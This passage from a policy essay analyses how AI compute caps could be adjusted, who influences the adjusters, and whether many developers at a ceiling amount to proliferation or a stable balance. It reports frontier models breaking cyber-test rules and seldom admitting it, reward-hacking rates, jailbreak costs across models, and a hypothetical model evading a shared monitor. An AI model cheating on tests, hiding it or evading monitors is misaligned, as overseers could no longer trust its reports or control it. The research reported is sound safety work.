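A formula can lower the cap without meetings or votes. The law sets a starting cap and a yearly rate of algorithmic progress, and the cap falls at that rate. But published estimates of the rate differ. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates are threefold or sixfold a year.

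| Yearly gain written into the law | Cap after three years, starting from 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2.5× (a doubling every nine months) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10²³ |

After three years, the caps in the last two rows differ by a factor of eight, because one is divided by three each year and the other by six. Under the threefold rate, a developer could still legally repeat the training run of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The sixfold rate would allow less than a sixth of that compute.

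Someone drafting such a law in 2024 would probably have chosen 2.5 or 3, since the sixfold estimate only appeared at the end of 2025. The law could require a new estimate every year to keep the figure current. Governments already make similar adjustments for inflation. The United States raises its income tax brackets in line with a price index, and in 2017 Congress switched to an index that grows more slowly, which raised future taxes a little without changing the brackets themselves. Whoever estimated algorithmic progress could likewise shift the cap without attracting much attention.

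Regulators would also depend on the companies they regulate for information about how much methods have improved. Estimates based on published models leave out secret methods, and a leading developer that wanted a higher cap would have good reason to understate its own improvements.

### Experts with two governments above them

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has experts adjust the limits but lets two governments overrule them. Its Coalition Technical Body has divisions for tracking chips, checking how owners use them and controlling research. A Director-General runs the body for a four-year term, renewable once. The body answers to an Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China. The council appoints the Director-General and can dismiss them at any time.

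| Decision | Who takes it | If the two governments disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to a compute limit | The Director-General alone, for 30 days | The change lapses and the old limit returns |
| Ordinary change to a compute limit | The technical body, subject to a veto by either government | The old limit stays |
| Approval of a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors, both in writing | The run doesn't go ahead |
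| Surprise inspection of a suspected site | The council, by consensus | No inspection takes place |
| Amendment to the agreement itself | The council, by consensus | The text stays as it is |

The Director-General can use the emergency power when waiting would be a security risk. It covers the compute limits, the size of chip clusters that people may keep without monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. The draft doesn't specify whether the Director-General could issue the same order again on day 31.

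Other countries have much less influence. The council can invite them to its debates, and they can suggest amendments, but the council can ignore their suggestions. An amendment takes effect once the council members agree on it. Every country may attend the review conferences, which are held every three years. By the usual estimates, the compute allowed under a fixed cap would become 27 to 216 times as effective between two conferences. Scher and colleagues chose three years because AI changes quickly, and they say the interval may have to be shorter.

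The council can also admit new members, and each would have a veto. If each member independently had a 20 per cent chance of objecting to a given change, a council of two would block 36 per cent of changes and a council of five would block 67 per cent.

Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But it also makes the limits hard to tighten, which regulators will need to do whenever methods improve. The rule works best if the agreement's restrictions on research succeed, so that the limits rarely have to change.

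### Regulators acting under delegated powers

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law by adopting a *delegated act*, a rule it writes itself under powers granted by the European Parliament and the member states. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for instance because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

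Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to the Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit. Each then has three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. A majority of the Parliament's members or a qualified majority in the Council can stop the act, but neither institution can substitute a different number. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power altogether.

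So far the Commission does not seem to have hurried to update the compute threshold. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of it among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had asked for an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The rules on AI models became enforceable in August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Since the Act entered into force in August 2024, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP has become roughly 13 to 67 times as effective.

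"The state of the art" could justify moving the threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a smaller training run now produces an equally capable model. But Bertuzzi also wrote that tens of models would soon cross the threshold, and a regulator who wanted to concentrate on the few strongest would raise it.

California's SB 53 gives its regulators less power. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only the legislature can change them. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the threshold from 2027.

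In November, Governor Newsom's administration recommended giving California the authority to cap recursive self-improvement and to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These powers would need new legislation. New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, so a change in California wouldn't automatically apply there.

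Federal agencies have held similar powers and lost them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report, and to update the definition regularly. The order's 10²⁶ threshold was meant to apply only until the Secretary issued the first definition. The department had proposed detailed reporting rules but had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

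The Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the chip export rule whose threshold followed open-weight models, could have moved even faster, because American export rules don't need the public consultation that most federal regulations do. But the next administration dropped the rule. A regulator can adjust a limit quickly under a power that one president creates by decree, but developers can't count on the limit lasting after that president leaves office.

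### Bargaining over each change

In Plan A, the United States and China settle disputes over the capability ceiling as they arise. One dispute, over continual learning, ends with the two presidents agreeing to a ban. The AI Futures Project expects governments would end up banning whatever "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considered unsafe.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half a deal. The plan explains in detail how each country would watch the other's chips and could destroy the other's data centres if the deal broke down, but it has no procedure for deciding what companies may do with the chips while the deal holds. The essay argues that agreements normally limit what a powerful country can get by threats, and gives the example of the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is supposed to produce settlements that differ from what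 the stronger side could impose.

The critic doubts the gap is an accident. With only two parties, neither can outvote the other, and a procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China. Other countries could hold a casting vote, but then both powers would have to accept that they might be outvoted.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the authors had argued about how much structure to include and still think they chose correctly. He would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. Even without one, he thinks governments that can see each other's research and threaten each other's data centres would handle problems better than governments do now.

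The critic answered that the missing procedure could keep the deal from being signed. A leader in Washington or Beijing would be accepting a definite danger, that a rival could cripple their economy, in exchange for protection from an uncertain one. The rival might use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China, for example, might decide that it depended less on AI chips than the United States did and would gain if both sides lost their chips. Nuclear deterrence also has a clear trigger, because radar can detect missiles, while the trigger here would be the opinion of experts who often disagree.

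Kokotajlo may be right that the deal, once in force, would be better than the present situation, but that doesn't help if neither country signs it. However, written procedures are weaker than the critic's example suggests. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a more promising procedure. If its members can't reach consensus, they can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed with a two-thirds vote. That vote must include majorities of both developing and developed countries. The new limit then binds all members, including those that voted against it, and takes effect about six months later without a new treaty. An AI agreement could copy this, but the United States and China own most of the world's AI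 chips and would probably insist on vetoes.

### A tenfold improvement, three months after a review

Suppose three months after regulators finish their yearly review, researchers publish a method that cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of ten. A training run at the cap can now produce a model that would previously have taken ten times as much compute.

| Who adjusts the limit | Earliest change | Who can block it | What developers can predict |
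|---|---|---|---|
| A formula with a fixed rate | None | Nobody, unless legislators amend the law | The exact cap on any future date |
| A formula with a new estimate each year | After nine months | Whoever makes the estimate | How regulators will calculate the cap, and roughly the result |
| Scher and colleagues' technical body | The same day, for 30 days | The United States or China | Very little, since limits can change overnight |
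| The European Commission | After about four months | The Commission, the Parliament or the Council | That they will have some months' warning |
| California, through an ordinary bill | After about 21 months | Either house of the legislature, or the governor | That they will probably have a year's warning |
| Governments bargaining under Plan A | After a phone call, or never | The United States or China | Very little, since it depends on two leaders |

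A fixed formula keeps lowering the cap at its usual rate. If other methods also improve as fast as the formula assumes, effective compute at the cap stays ten times too high permanently. If the new method only brings forward progress that would have happened anyway, the formula catches up after 25 months at the threefold rate or 15 months at the sixfold rate.

The European estimate assumes that the Commission has a draft ready. The Commission normally invites public comments for four weeks before the three months for objections begin. In the meantime, it can designate individual models as posing systemic risk even if developers used less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train them, so delays in changing the threshold do limited harm. A cap would need a similar backup, such as a power to forbid a particular training run below the limit.

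Ordinary European legislation takes longer, but it can take less than eight months. The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July.

In California, the next annual recommendation would come nine months after the discovery. An ordinary bill passed later that year would take effect the following January. The legislature doesn't have to wait for the department's recommendation, and with a two-thirds vote in both houses it could make the change immediately.

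The technical body can respond fastest. Its list of approved techniques is another defence, because developers couldn't legally use the new method in runs above 10²² FLOP until the body approved it. But smaller runs need no approval, so the method would make them ten times as effective immediately.

Hidden projects would also gain. The 16 H100 chips that anyone may keep outside a monitored site could match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten weeks instead of two years. The Director-General could lower the limit on unmonitored clusters by emergency order, but only for 30 days. Scher and colleagues give countries 120 days to move their clusters into monitored sites when the agreement begins, so the order could easily expire before anyone had finished complying.

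Training runs already under way also complicate any fast adjustment. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs around $100 million, and a sudden cut in the limit could waste most of that. If regulators exempt runs that have already begun, companies will rush to start large runs whenever a breakthrough appears. A reasonable compromise would let existing runs continue under the old limit as long as they didn't switch to the new method.

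A quick cut would also help followers catch up. In the earlier example, the leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and the nearer follower with 10²⁵. With the new method, the follower's next model can match the leader's current one. If the cap stays at 10²⁶, the leader can move ahead again with a run that has ten times the effective compute of its last. If regulators cut the cap to 10²⁵ to hold capability steady, neither company may train with more than that, so the follower draws level as soon as it finishes its run. Leaders would therefore have a strong interest in delaying the cut and followers in speeding it up, whatever their views on safety.

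### Who influences the adjusters

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the leading companies should not shape these rules. He believes Dario Amodei's worries about AI are sincere, but calls Amodei's September plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public, and the plan would have required other companies to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already used. Karpf expects the company to revise its proposals if they ever hinder it.

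Part of that plan was to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, which Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, since he often sees Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply to work at the company, while those who earned the same would depend on funders with a stake in its success. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

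Amodei's call for a law instead of voluntary commitments, in his November essay, answers part of this. But pay would still be a problem for any expert body that sets a cap, because the people who best understand how much a new training method helps mostly work for AI companies, or could.

In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, also accused Anthropic of capture, writing that it was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blaming it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Axios reported this month that he had also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". But Karpf wants the government to regulate the industry more aggressively and on its own terms, while Sacks objects that the rules would protect large companies from small ones.

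Both could be right about the motive, and the rules could still be worth having. It helps to judge an adjustment by which companies it favours. Expensive licensing below the ceiling favours leaders, who can afford it more easily, while a fixed ceiling favours followers, who still have room to grow. Leaders will probably lobby hardest to raise the ceiling when followers are about to reach it, which in the worked example is less than two years after the cap begins.

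A fixed formula is the hardest for companies to capture, because once the law is in force they have nobody to persuade. They would have to influence the choice of rate before then. An expert body is easier to capture, though open hearings, published calculations and a ban on members moving straight into industry jobs would reduce the risk. When states bargain over the limits, companies can lobby their own government to take a harder line, and the other country cannot stop them.

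### Easier to lower than to raise

A cap that is too low delays useful models, but one that is too high may let somebody train a dangerous model that nobody can recall, which is a good reason to make cuts easier than increases. Under such a rule, either the United States or China could lower the cap, but both would have to agree to raise it. The cap would then be the lower of their two preferred limits.

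Better algorithms strengthen the case for erring towards a low cap, because they gradually undo an excessive cut. Suppose regulators misjudge a new method and cut the cap to half the level they intended. They can correct the mistake by leaving the cap unchanged until algorithms are twice as efficient, which takes about eight months if efficiency triples each year and less than five if it grows sixfold. If they had instead set the cap twice as high as intended, it would be four times too high after the same period.

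If an agreement also slows research, as Scher and colleagues hope, the effects of an excessive cut last much longer. If methods improved by only 10 per cent a year, they would take more than seven years to make up for a cap set at half the right level. Such an agreement needs a workable way to raise the cap again.

The rule also lets any government whose companies are behind lower the cap to stop a rival's next model, while claiming to be worried about safety. A treaty could limit the damage by allowing each country only one such cut a year, limiting the cut to a set factor, and requiring the country to publish its evidence. It could also make each cut expire at the next yearly review. Thirty days seems too short, for the reasons above.

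### When the adjusters deadlock

Governments rarely amend arms-control treaties. According to Scher and colleagues, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, have never formally amended it, and neither have the members of the Outer Space Treaty. An AI agreement is therefore likely to spend long periods under whatever rule applies when its members can't agree.

| Rule during a deadlock | Effective compute at the cap after two years | Who gains by refusing to agree |
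|---|---|---|
| The last agreed cap stays | 9 to 36 times higher | Followers, and anyone who wants more capable AI |
| The cap keeps falling at a set rate | About the same, if the rate is right | Followers, and anyone who wants capability held down |
| The cap expires | No limit | Leaders with spare chips |

The first rule amounts to a fixed cap, so a deadlock lets capability rise even though it looks cautious. This happens under Scher and colleagues' agreement if its controls on research fail. Plan A has no rule for a deadlock. Each country would presumably continue to regulate its own companies, so companies in the more permissive country could use the disputed method until the other government threatened to act.

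A veto is also worth more to the follower's government than to the leader's. Suppose American companies have reached the cap and China's best developer is 1.7 years behind. If the United States proposes a higher cap, China can refuse until its own developer reaches the current one. But if the cap would expire without a new agreement, the American government has the advantage, because its companies own more chips and could pull ahead immediately.

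Two governments could combine these methods. A formula would lower the cap by default, experts could make larger cuts lasting until the next review, and any increase would need both governments' consent. If the governments deadlocked, capability would stay roughly steady instead of rising. They would still have to agree on the formula's rate of reduction when they signed, and a rate that was too slow would stay in force until they agreed to correct it.

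## The argument that many developers at the ceiling are dangerous proliferation

Unless governments hold followers back separately, a ceiling eventually brings many developers to a level that only a few had reached before. People who worry about this call it *proliferation*, a word best known from the spread of nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, uses it for powerful AI, with both peaceful and harmful uses, that becomes available to a wide range of people, including terrorists and rogue states. The argument against a crowded ceiling has four premises:

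1. Models at the ceiling can do serious harm, or will be able to once algorithms improve.
2. Each additional developer adds a chance of misuse, theft, accident or open release.
3. Safeguards vary, so the least careful developer sets the level of risk.
4. A crowded field strengthens the urge to break out.

### How dangerous the permitted models would be

The best models of late 2026 can probably do serious harm if nothing restrains them. Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network without deliberately planting any way to break in. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, found a way in and solved the exercise. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the newer model as highly capable in biology, though not a distinct step up from earlier models.

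The US government already treats some models as too dangerous to release with weak safeguards. In June it restricted access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its public release, because of a cybersecurity-related *jailbreak* (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards). It lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

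Smaller models look much less dangerous. In August 2025, OpenAI deliberately trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at creating biological threats and at hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the result still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level for biological risk. MIRI estimates that the larger version of gpt-oss took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a ceiling near that level would have been fairly safe in those two fields in 2025. In the sixteen months since, better methods have made the same compute roughly 4 to 11 times as effective.

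Whether the premise is true therefore depends on how high the ceiling is. It is clearly true at 10²⁷ FLOP, since most of this year's Claude models used less than a tenth of that. At 10²⁴ FLOP it was probably false in 2025, but it becomes more plausible every year the ceiling stays fixed.

### How the risk grows with the number of developers

If each of n developers has an independent chance p of a serious failure in a given year, the chance of at least one failure is

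1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2 per cent, three developers give a chance of about 6 per cent and thirty give about 45 per cent. The 2 per cent is only an example, since nobody has measured the real figure. The result also depends on whether developers fail for separate reasons or for the same one:

| Developers | 2% each, independent | 2% each, about half from a shared cause | 2% each, entirely from a shared cause | 0.2% each, independent |
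|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 6% | 4% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 18% | 11% | 2% | 2% |
| 30 | 45% | 27% | 2% | 6% |

A shared cause makes a year without a failure more likely, but it doesn't reduce the average number of failures. Thirty developers, each with a 2 per cent risk of failure a year, have a combined average of 0.6 failures a year in all three cases. If the cause is entirely shared, all thirty fail together in one year out of fifty on average. This is better than independent failures if a single failure would be a catastrophe, and possibly worse if the world could cope with one failure but not with thirty at once.

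Some evidence suggests that developers share weaknesses. The AI Security Institute gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models cyber tests with explicit rules, and all five broke the rules, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When questioned later, the models admitted to wrongdoing in fewer than half of the cases. The institute had not prompted any of them to cheat, and its automated monitor may have missed some cases. Two companies are a small sample, but they train their models in similar ways, and followers who copy those methods may well inherit the flaw.

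The last column of the table shows that if common rules, such as inspections and mandatory safeguards, cut each developer's risk to a tenth, thirty developers are about as safe as three were without those rules. But common rules can also create a shared cause of failure. If a regulator requires everyone to use the same monitoring method and a model learns to evade it, every developer is exposed.

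The formula suits theft and accidents fairly well. Each developer keeps dangerous models in its own data centres and runs its own training, so thirty developers give spies more targets and create more opportunities for mistakes. The formula suits misuse less well, because extra developers give the same terrorists more models to try. The quality of the weakest safeguards therefore matters more than the number of developers.

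Open release depends on how developers judge the risk, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge it. Philosophers call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. When any member of a group can take an irreversible step alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Suppose that publishing a certain model would be a mistake, and that each developer, judging independently and in good faith, has a 5 per cent chance of thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 14 per cent with three developers and 79 per cent with thirty. If publication needs a regulator's consent, the decision depends on the regulator's judgement instead, although that may be wrong too.

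Once one developer has openly released a model at the ceiling, another developer adds much less risk of misuse, because attackers can already download an equally capable model. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public one, so if the ceiling is near the current frontier, an open release at the ceiling could come early. The argument that having many developers is dangerous is therefore strongest where regulators also ban developers from openly releasing models at the ceiling.

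### The least careful developer

Safeguards differ widely even among well-known companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) measured how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable jailbreak for each of four leading models. A jailbreak counted only if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. FAR.AI split known jailbreaks into components, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts.

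| Model | Cost of finding a reusable jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields, $24 for cyber alone |

If one model refuses an attacker, the attacker can try another, so FAR.AI concludes that security depends heavily on the frontier model with the weakest safeguards among those the attacker can use. The cost estimates assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools with little effort, and an expert would find more ways to get past the safeguards.

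Newer models also differ in how well they resist jailbreaks, though those from leading companies are closer together. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by an AI security company, a single jailbreak attempt for chemical weapons had a 1.4 per cent chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9 and 6.2 per cent. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts for chemical weapons would be 13 per cent against the OpenAI model and 44 per cent against Google's. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent for the best-defended model to 11.4 per cent for the worst, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

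The gap is wider for *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent cheats to complete its task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot cheated often, but two closed models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7, cheated more.

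These results support the claim that safeguards vary, but they don't show that the weak ones always belong to followers. Google is one of the three leaders, and two of the weakest results are from its models. A small field can also include a careless developer. If half of all developers had weak safeguards, as in FAR.AI's very small sample, three developers chosen at random would include a weak one seven times out of eight, and thirty would almost always include one. Limiting the number of developers therefore helps prevent misuse mainly if regulators choose the careful ones.

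A common standard might help more. FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence. It has published a minimum standard of defences that leading companies already use, which would make the weakest closed model much harder to exploit, however many developers there were.

It would do less for open-weight models. Many safeguards are filters and monitors that run on the developer's computers, and anyone who downloads the model can run it without them or train it further until it stops refusing. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening once the testers had turned off the surrounding filters. OpenAI corrected this before launch. If it had published that version's parameters instead, anyone could have run the model without the filters, and OpenAI could not have recalled the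 copies.

### Racing with many rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking fewer precautions makes a team faster. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

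A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. "Enmity", e, measures how much teams mind losing to each other. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means capability matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. Take the case in which teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

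s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose from its own recklessness. The paper also solves the cases in which each team knows only its own capability and in which everyone's capability is public. Its formulas give these results when µ is 4 and e is 1:

| Teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If all capabilities are public |
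|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 32% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 64% | 65% |
| 30 | 87% | 87% | 87% |

Danger rises with the number of teams in every column, and when there are few teams, it also rises as they have more information. When capabilities are public, the top team bases its precautions on its lead over the second team, taking few if the lead is small and none if the two are level.

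The result on numbers has one exception. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, but with thirty teams the chance is 69 per cent.

Having many developers at the ceiling resembles the model's dangerous cases, because they are close in capability and inspectors may have told each of them where the others stand. But the model describes a race already under way, with no agreement or inspectors, so it is a better guide to what happens after a developer breaks the cap than to whether any developer will.

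A later paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), helps with the question of whether developers will keep to an agreement. In its model, a country that wins safely gets 1 and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The safety level is 0.85 for racing and 1 for a moratorium. Suppose that 0.85 means a 15 per cent chance of disaster, and that a country racing alone is certain to win. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 to it. If two equal countries both pause, each expects 1 − W/2, so they keep pausing as long as W is below 0.3.

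With thirty equal countries, pausing is worth less to each, because each has only a one in thirty chance of winning later. They keep pausing only if W is below about 0.16. In this model, then, having more countries increases the temptation to break out. But going from two countries to thirty only halves the advantage each can resist, and many more countries have to resist it.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies how fast companies race when they share the danger. A company that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier and a better chance of commercial leadership, but it counts only its own part of the added risk. In an illustrative scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one rule limited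 every company's research, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4 per cent.

The effect of adding companies depends on where the danger comes from. If the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of companies, each company races harder as more join. If each company adds a fixed amount of danger, companies may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Gan also cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that splitting an industry into more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

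Gan finds that a common rule achieves far more than restraint by a single company. This weakens the proliferation argument, because it suggests that the number of companies matters less once a rule binds them all. But the rule has to limit speed. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its compute on safety lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 per cent.

The other result is that if every company published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. This is close to the opposite of what the proliferation argument predicts. Gan points out that real companies publish late, keep some research private and would inform foreign rivals by publishing. The model also includes only the danger that AI escapes control, so it leaves out the danger from criminals who use what the companies publish.

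The theory is less clear about whether developers should know one another's progress. Gan describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep pacing themselves, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger. The results may differ because firms that can respond to each other need to see whether the other is cooperating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals see a firm's internal progress only after a delay, which is closer to how AI companies behave now. Most of these models have two players, so conclusions about thirty developers involve some guesswork. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that the real race may have more players, including companies and smaller states.

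Experiments with people suggest that a developer's position matters as well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they responded to what their opponent had just done. Followers who have caught up at a ceiling might therefore behave more cautiously than they did before. But if one developer exceeds the ceiling, all the others are behind again and may become less cautious. Governments may react in the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

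### A ceiling low enough that numbers don't matter

Defenders of a uniform ceiling have a strong reply, which is that the number of developers beneath the ceiling doesn't matter if it is set where models are safe. Thieves would gain little from stealing such a model, and weak safeguards would do little harm. If thirty such models would be too dangerous, defenders can argue that the ceiling is too high.

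The ceiling is safe enough for this to work only if it excludes every model that *The Closing Window* counts as catastrophically dangerous. Those are models that can cause catastrophic harm directly, models that can substantially help to develop another model that could do so, and models that people could modify to do either. The second kind is probably the hardest to exclude, because today's leading models already speed up the work of building their successors.

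Regulators would have to test the permitted models as an attacker would use them, without filters and after further training, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They would also have to let the models reason for a long time, because a limit on training compute doesn't limit how long a finished model runs. They would have to repeat the tests and lower the ceiling as methods improved. Having more developers under the ceiling may make this harder, since they will probably find better methods sooner.

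Any remaining risk also has to be very small. To keep the overall yearly chance of a serious failure below 1 per cent, three independent developers can each carry a risk of about one in 300, but thirty can each carry only about one in 3,000. The number of developers therefore matters unless the risk from each is negligible.

A mistake about the ceiling is also harder to correct when many developers have reached it. Training a large model leaves copies on many chips, as well as versions that developers save during training. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. According to *The Closing Window*, nobody yet knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. If a permitted model turned out to be dangerous, inspectors would face this problem at thirty companies instead of three.

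Even if models trained at the ceiling were perfectly safe, there would still be a danger that a developer breaks out and trains above it. If thirty developers have skilled staff and large data centres, any of them could do so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* makes a similar point about models that are harmless except that they help with AI research. When such models spread, more people can work at the frontier, and it becomes harder for everyone to agree to pause.

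The reply is most convincing for a low ceiling such as MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP, provided regulators keep lowering it or research slows down. It doesn't work for the ceilings of 10²⁷ FLOP, which allow models that are already dangerous without safeguards. Those plans depend on licensing to make each developer safe enough. Regulators would have to limit the number of licences, or tighten the conditions as more developers arrived, to keep the total risk steady.

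## The argument that many developers at the ceiling form a stable balance

Some writers welcome a crowded ceiling. They think the greater danger is that one company or country gets far ahead, and that developers with similar models can restrain one another. Their argument has four premises:

1. A state or company with a wide lead may use it to dominate the others, and they may attack first to prevent this.
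2. States and companies that are nearly equal can check one another.
3. If they do their research in the open, each can see what the others are doing.
4. Nobody gains enough from a break-out to attempt one.

### The danger of a wide lead

A small lead matters most if AI systems take over AI research. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how such a lead could grow quickly until the leader could interfere with its rivals' AI projects and gain a decisive economic and then military advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect that rivals would not wait for this. Russia, for example, would not rely on an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. A state with a weak AI programme might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading projects or stealing their models.

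A wide lead could also threaten the leader's own citizens. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that a few people could choose the goals of AI systems used throughout the economy, government and the military, and counts this risk among the world's most pressing problems. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that letting AI improve itself as fast as possible is a power grab even if the resulting superintelligence obeys its owner perfectly, because a chief executive who commanded it might be able to control the US government. This is why Plan A, which he co-wrote, calls for dozens of companies to reach the frontier. He told 80,000 Hours that he would prefer AI companies to automate other people's jobs first and their own last, so that the public wouldn't fall far behind them in access to AI or understanding of it.

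Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could be enough once AI research is fully automated.

The balance argument has a problem whether small leads grow quickly or slowly. If they grow quickly, a wide lead is dangerous, but developers are also strongly tempted to exceed the ceiling. If they grow slowly, a developer gains little by exceeding the ceiling, but there is also less reason to fear a leader. The argument holds only if leads grow slowly while everyone obeys the ceiling, and if rivals can stop anyone who exceeds it before the new lead becomes decisive.

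### How near-equals could restrain one another

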